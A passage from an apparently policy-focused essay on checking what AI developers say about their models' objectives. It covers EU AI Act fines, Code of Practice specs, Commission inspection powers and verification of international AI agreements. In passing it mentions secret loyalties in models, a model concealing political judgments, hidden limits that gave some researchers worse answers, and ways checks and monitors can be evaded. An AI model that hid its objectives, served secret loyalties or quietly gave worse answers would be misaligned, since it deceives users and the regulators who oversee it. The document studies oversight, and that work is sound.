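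This duty alone does not require anyone to check whether the statement is true or the objective is good. A developer that wrote "time spent on the site" would satisfy it as fully as one that wrote "the user's long-term benefit", although the AI Office could question the reasons given. The wording also suits a system with one formula better than a chatbot trained on several reward signals. "Correct, helpful and safe answers" might accurately describe such a chatbot's objective, but it would not show how much helpfulness the developer would give up for safety.

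The most advanced models also come under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under Measure 7.1, developers that sign the Code commit to giving the AI Office a specification of how they intend each model to operate. The specification must include the model's principles, how the model should prioritise those principles and the instructions it receives, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories are presumed to comply with the Act.

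The Code is mainly about *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the AI Office needs specs to judge whether developers' precautions against these risks are appropriate. On his reading, a spec needs detail only where that detail could significantly affect such a risk. For instance, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that mildly favours its maker's products.

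The AI Office could also use the spec to look for omissions and false claims. Chan suggests comparing it with the developer's advertisements and tests. A company that advertises a model's ability to work on its own presumably has intentions about how independent the model should be, yet an earlier version of Claude's constitution contained no principles on autonomy. The AI Office could also compare the system prompts it receives with those that outsiders have extracted from the product. These checks take little effort, but a developer that lies carefully could pass them.

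The Code also touches on merit. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the developer defines the criteria for "acceptable" in its own safety framework. The AI Office can question those criteria, but the Code doesn't require anyone to determine whether the model's objective as a whole serves people well.

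### Penalties and inspections

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for new general-purpose models since August 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice for technology lawyers, says enforcement for existing models begins in 2027.

The Act's grounds for fining a company include intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The fine can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion.

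This ground for a fine concerns whether what a developer tells the Commission is true. It does not penalise a bad objective that the developer has reported honestly, although the Commission can also fine developers that breach the Act's other duties, such as reducing systemic risks. The word "incomplete" could matter for secret loyalties, because a spec that left one out might be misleading even if every sentence in it were true. Developers sometimes make false statements by mistake, and one that had taken reasonable care could argue that it was not negligent. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

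It is less clear whether the rule covers statements to the public. The Code lets a developer supply its spec to the AI Office as a link. A company that sent a link to its published spec would arguably have supplied that text to the Commission, and could be fined if the text was false. The rule might not cover a promise in a blog post that the company never sent to the Commission.

The European Commission needs evidence beyond the developer's word to find out whether a statement is true. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it, and they can get as much access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what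 the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn which behaviour they are testing.

The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts should count against a firm whose clients include the company under investigation, but some of the most experienced evaluators, such as Apollo Research and METR, have agreements with OpenAI.

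With these powers, the Commission could test a model against its spec and search it for hidden behaviour. It would also need training records to confirm what the developer rewarded. The regulation does not specifically list training records among its forms of access, but the list is not exhaustive and the Commission can separately request documents. Fingerprints published before training would help it tell whether those documents were genuine.

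In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A harmful objective could therefore contribute to a ban, but only if the developer also appeared to have broken the Act.

A US federal purchasing rule that Chan describes takes the opposite approach. An executive order requires language models that the government buys to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and open about ideological judgments. The government, as the customer, has chosen part of the objective itself and requires products to meet it. A model that conceals its political judgments would fail even if its vendor truthfully disclosed this in the spec. Government guidance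 allows agencies to ask vendors what they have done to make their models factual, but the order does not cover the rest of a model's spec.

### Agreements between states

Governments may also want to rely on one another's statements. A state that limits its own AI development could fall behind a rival that only claims to do the same. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agreements may depend on verification. It considers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state has accurately declared how it uses its chips, that those uses comply with the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses.

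*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines specific claims a state might make. The table combines its examples with those from Baker and colleagues and adds what each check would leave unsettled.

| Claim | Possible check | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where the state says they are | Inspectors count them and install cameras, or the chips report their location | What the chips are doing |
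| A model came from the declared code and data | Inspectors re-run parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust | Whether that code and data produce a safe model |
| These chips did not carry out a large training run | Inspectors account for the chips' working hours, or limit the connections between groups of chips | Whether a smaller run could produce a dangerous model |
| The model that passed a safety test is the one in use | Secure hardware runs the test and confirms the model's identity | Whether the test detects the danger |

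A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But if somebody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers, a device elsewhere could impersonate the chip.

Limiting the connections between chips relies on the fact that chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are short. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything outside. The group could still serve users, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to read any of the state's code.

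Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to catch a violation. Three are technical: one uses security features built into the chips, another would use separate devices to intercept the data that chips exchange (as FlexHEG does), and the third would use separate devices to measure such things as power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These could provide some assurance fairly soon, but states could probably get round the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

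Combining several imperfect methods can make a violation much more likely to be caught. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. But a state could weaken all three at once by involving only a few loyal people, so the real chance might be much higher.

Even perfect checks would not show that an agreement was worth having. Baker and colleagues warn that it is still hard to tell which technical rules achieve a policy's aims. Inspectors might prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, or that it scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. Someone would still have to analyse whether those limits make anyone safer.

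Scher and Thiergart face this problem in choosing a rule. They say an ideal agreement might allow a state to develop a dangerous AI system only after other countries had approved its argument that the system was safe. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on the size of training runs as a proxy because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define that rule. Suppose a treaty forbids runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent. States could train such models while obeying the treaty, and inspectors could truthfully confirm their compliance. The parties could lower the limit each year, but they would have to agree on how much.

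Scher and Thiergart also suggest that states could agree to design their AI systems to follow shared principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. For much more capable systems, it may be as hard as the alignment problem in general, because states would need to ensure that the systems had really learned those principles.

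### The costs of disclosure

A successful audit can make a bad objective look better than it is. If the invented company displayed an "independently verified" badge beside its feed, some users would think the auditors recommended the feed, when they had only checked the arithmetic. The company could reduce the confusion by printing the formula next to the badge, but most people would probably read only the badge. Similarly, a user who learns that a chatbot follows 98 per cent of its spec may not ask what the spec leaves out.

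Checking statements can also encourage developers to promise less. For example, a chatbot's spec might require it to mention at least two competitors whenever someone asks for product advice. If it breaks this rule in 30 of 100 such conversations by mentioning only its maker's products, its adherence rate is 70 per cent. The company could claim a much higher rate, without changing the chatbot, by changing the rule to "aim to be fair when discussing products". Chan replies that a developer might omit a difficult rule from its public spec, keep working towards it internally and announce it after succeeding. Until then, however, outsiders could not hold the developer to that rule.

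Disclosure may also reveal trade secrets. Chan notes that the methods developers use to make models follow a spec also make the models more useful, so competitors would like to know them. Publishing the signs a company monitors could help attackers avoid detection. For a chatbot, most of the sensitive material concerns how the developer achieves the objective, and OpenAI has shown that a company can publish a long spec without its training recipe. The objective and the method are harder to separate for a feed, whose exact ranking model is useful to both critics and spammers.

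The Code tries to protect secrets by requiring two versions of each report. The AI Office receives the full text, apart from anything that national security law requires the developer to remove. The public receives a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer may omit sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore catch a lie, but people who might disagree with the objective may not learn what it is.

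Giving officials private access also creates a risk. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to very large AI projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that relies on control of the chips.

The main argument for accepting these costs is that people cannot debate an objective they don't know about. Twitter's users could already debate the effects of its ranking code before it was published, but publication gave critics a possible cause to debate, the heavy weight on replies. Without the code, they could have asked Twitter for a better feed but would have had little idea which part of the formula to change.

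Some effects are also too rare for outsiders to notice. If Anthropic had said nothing about its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, the researchers who received worse answers would probably have taken them for ordinary mistakes. Other companies may have concluded from the criticism of Anthropic that they should keep such policies secret, which is one reason to require disclosure by law.
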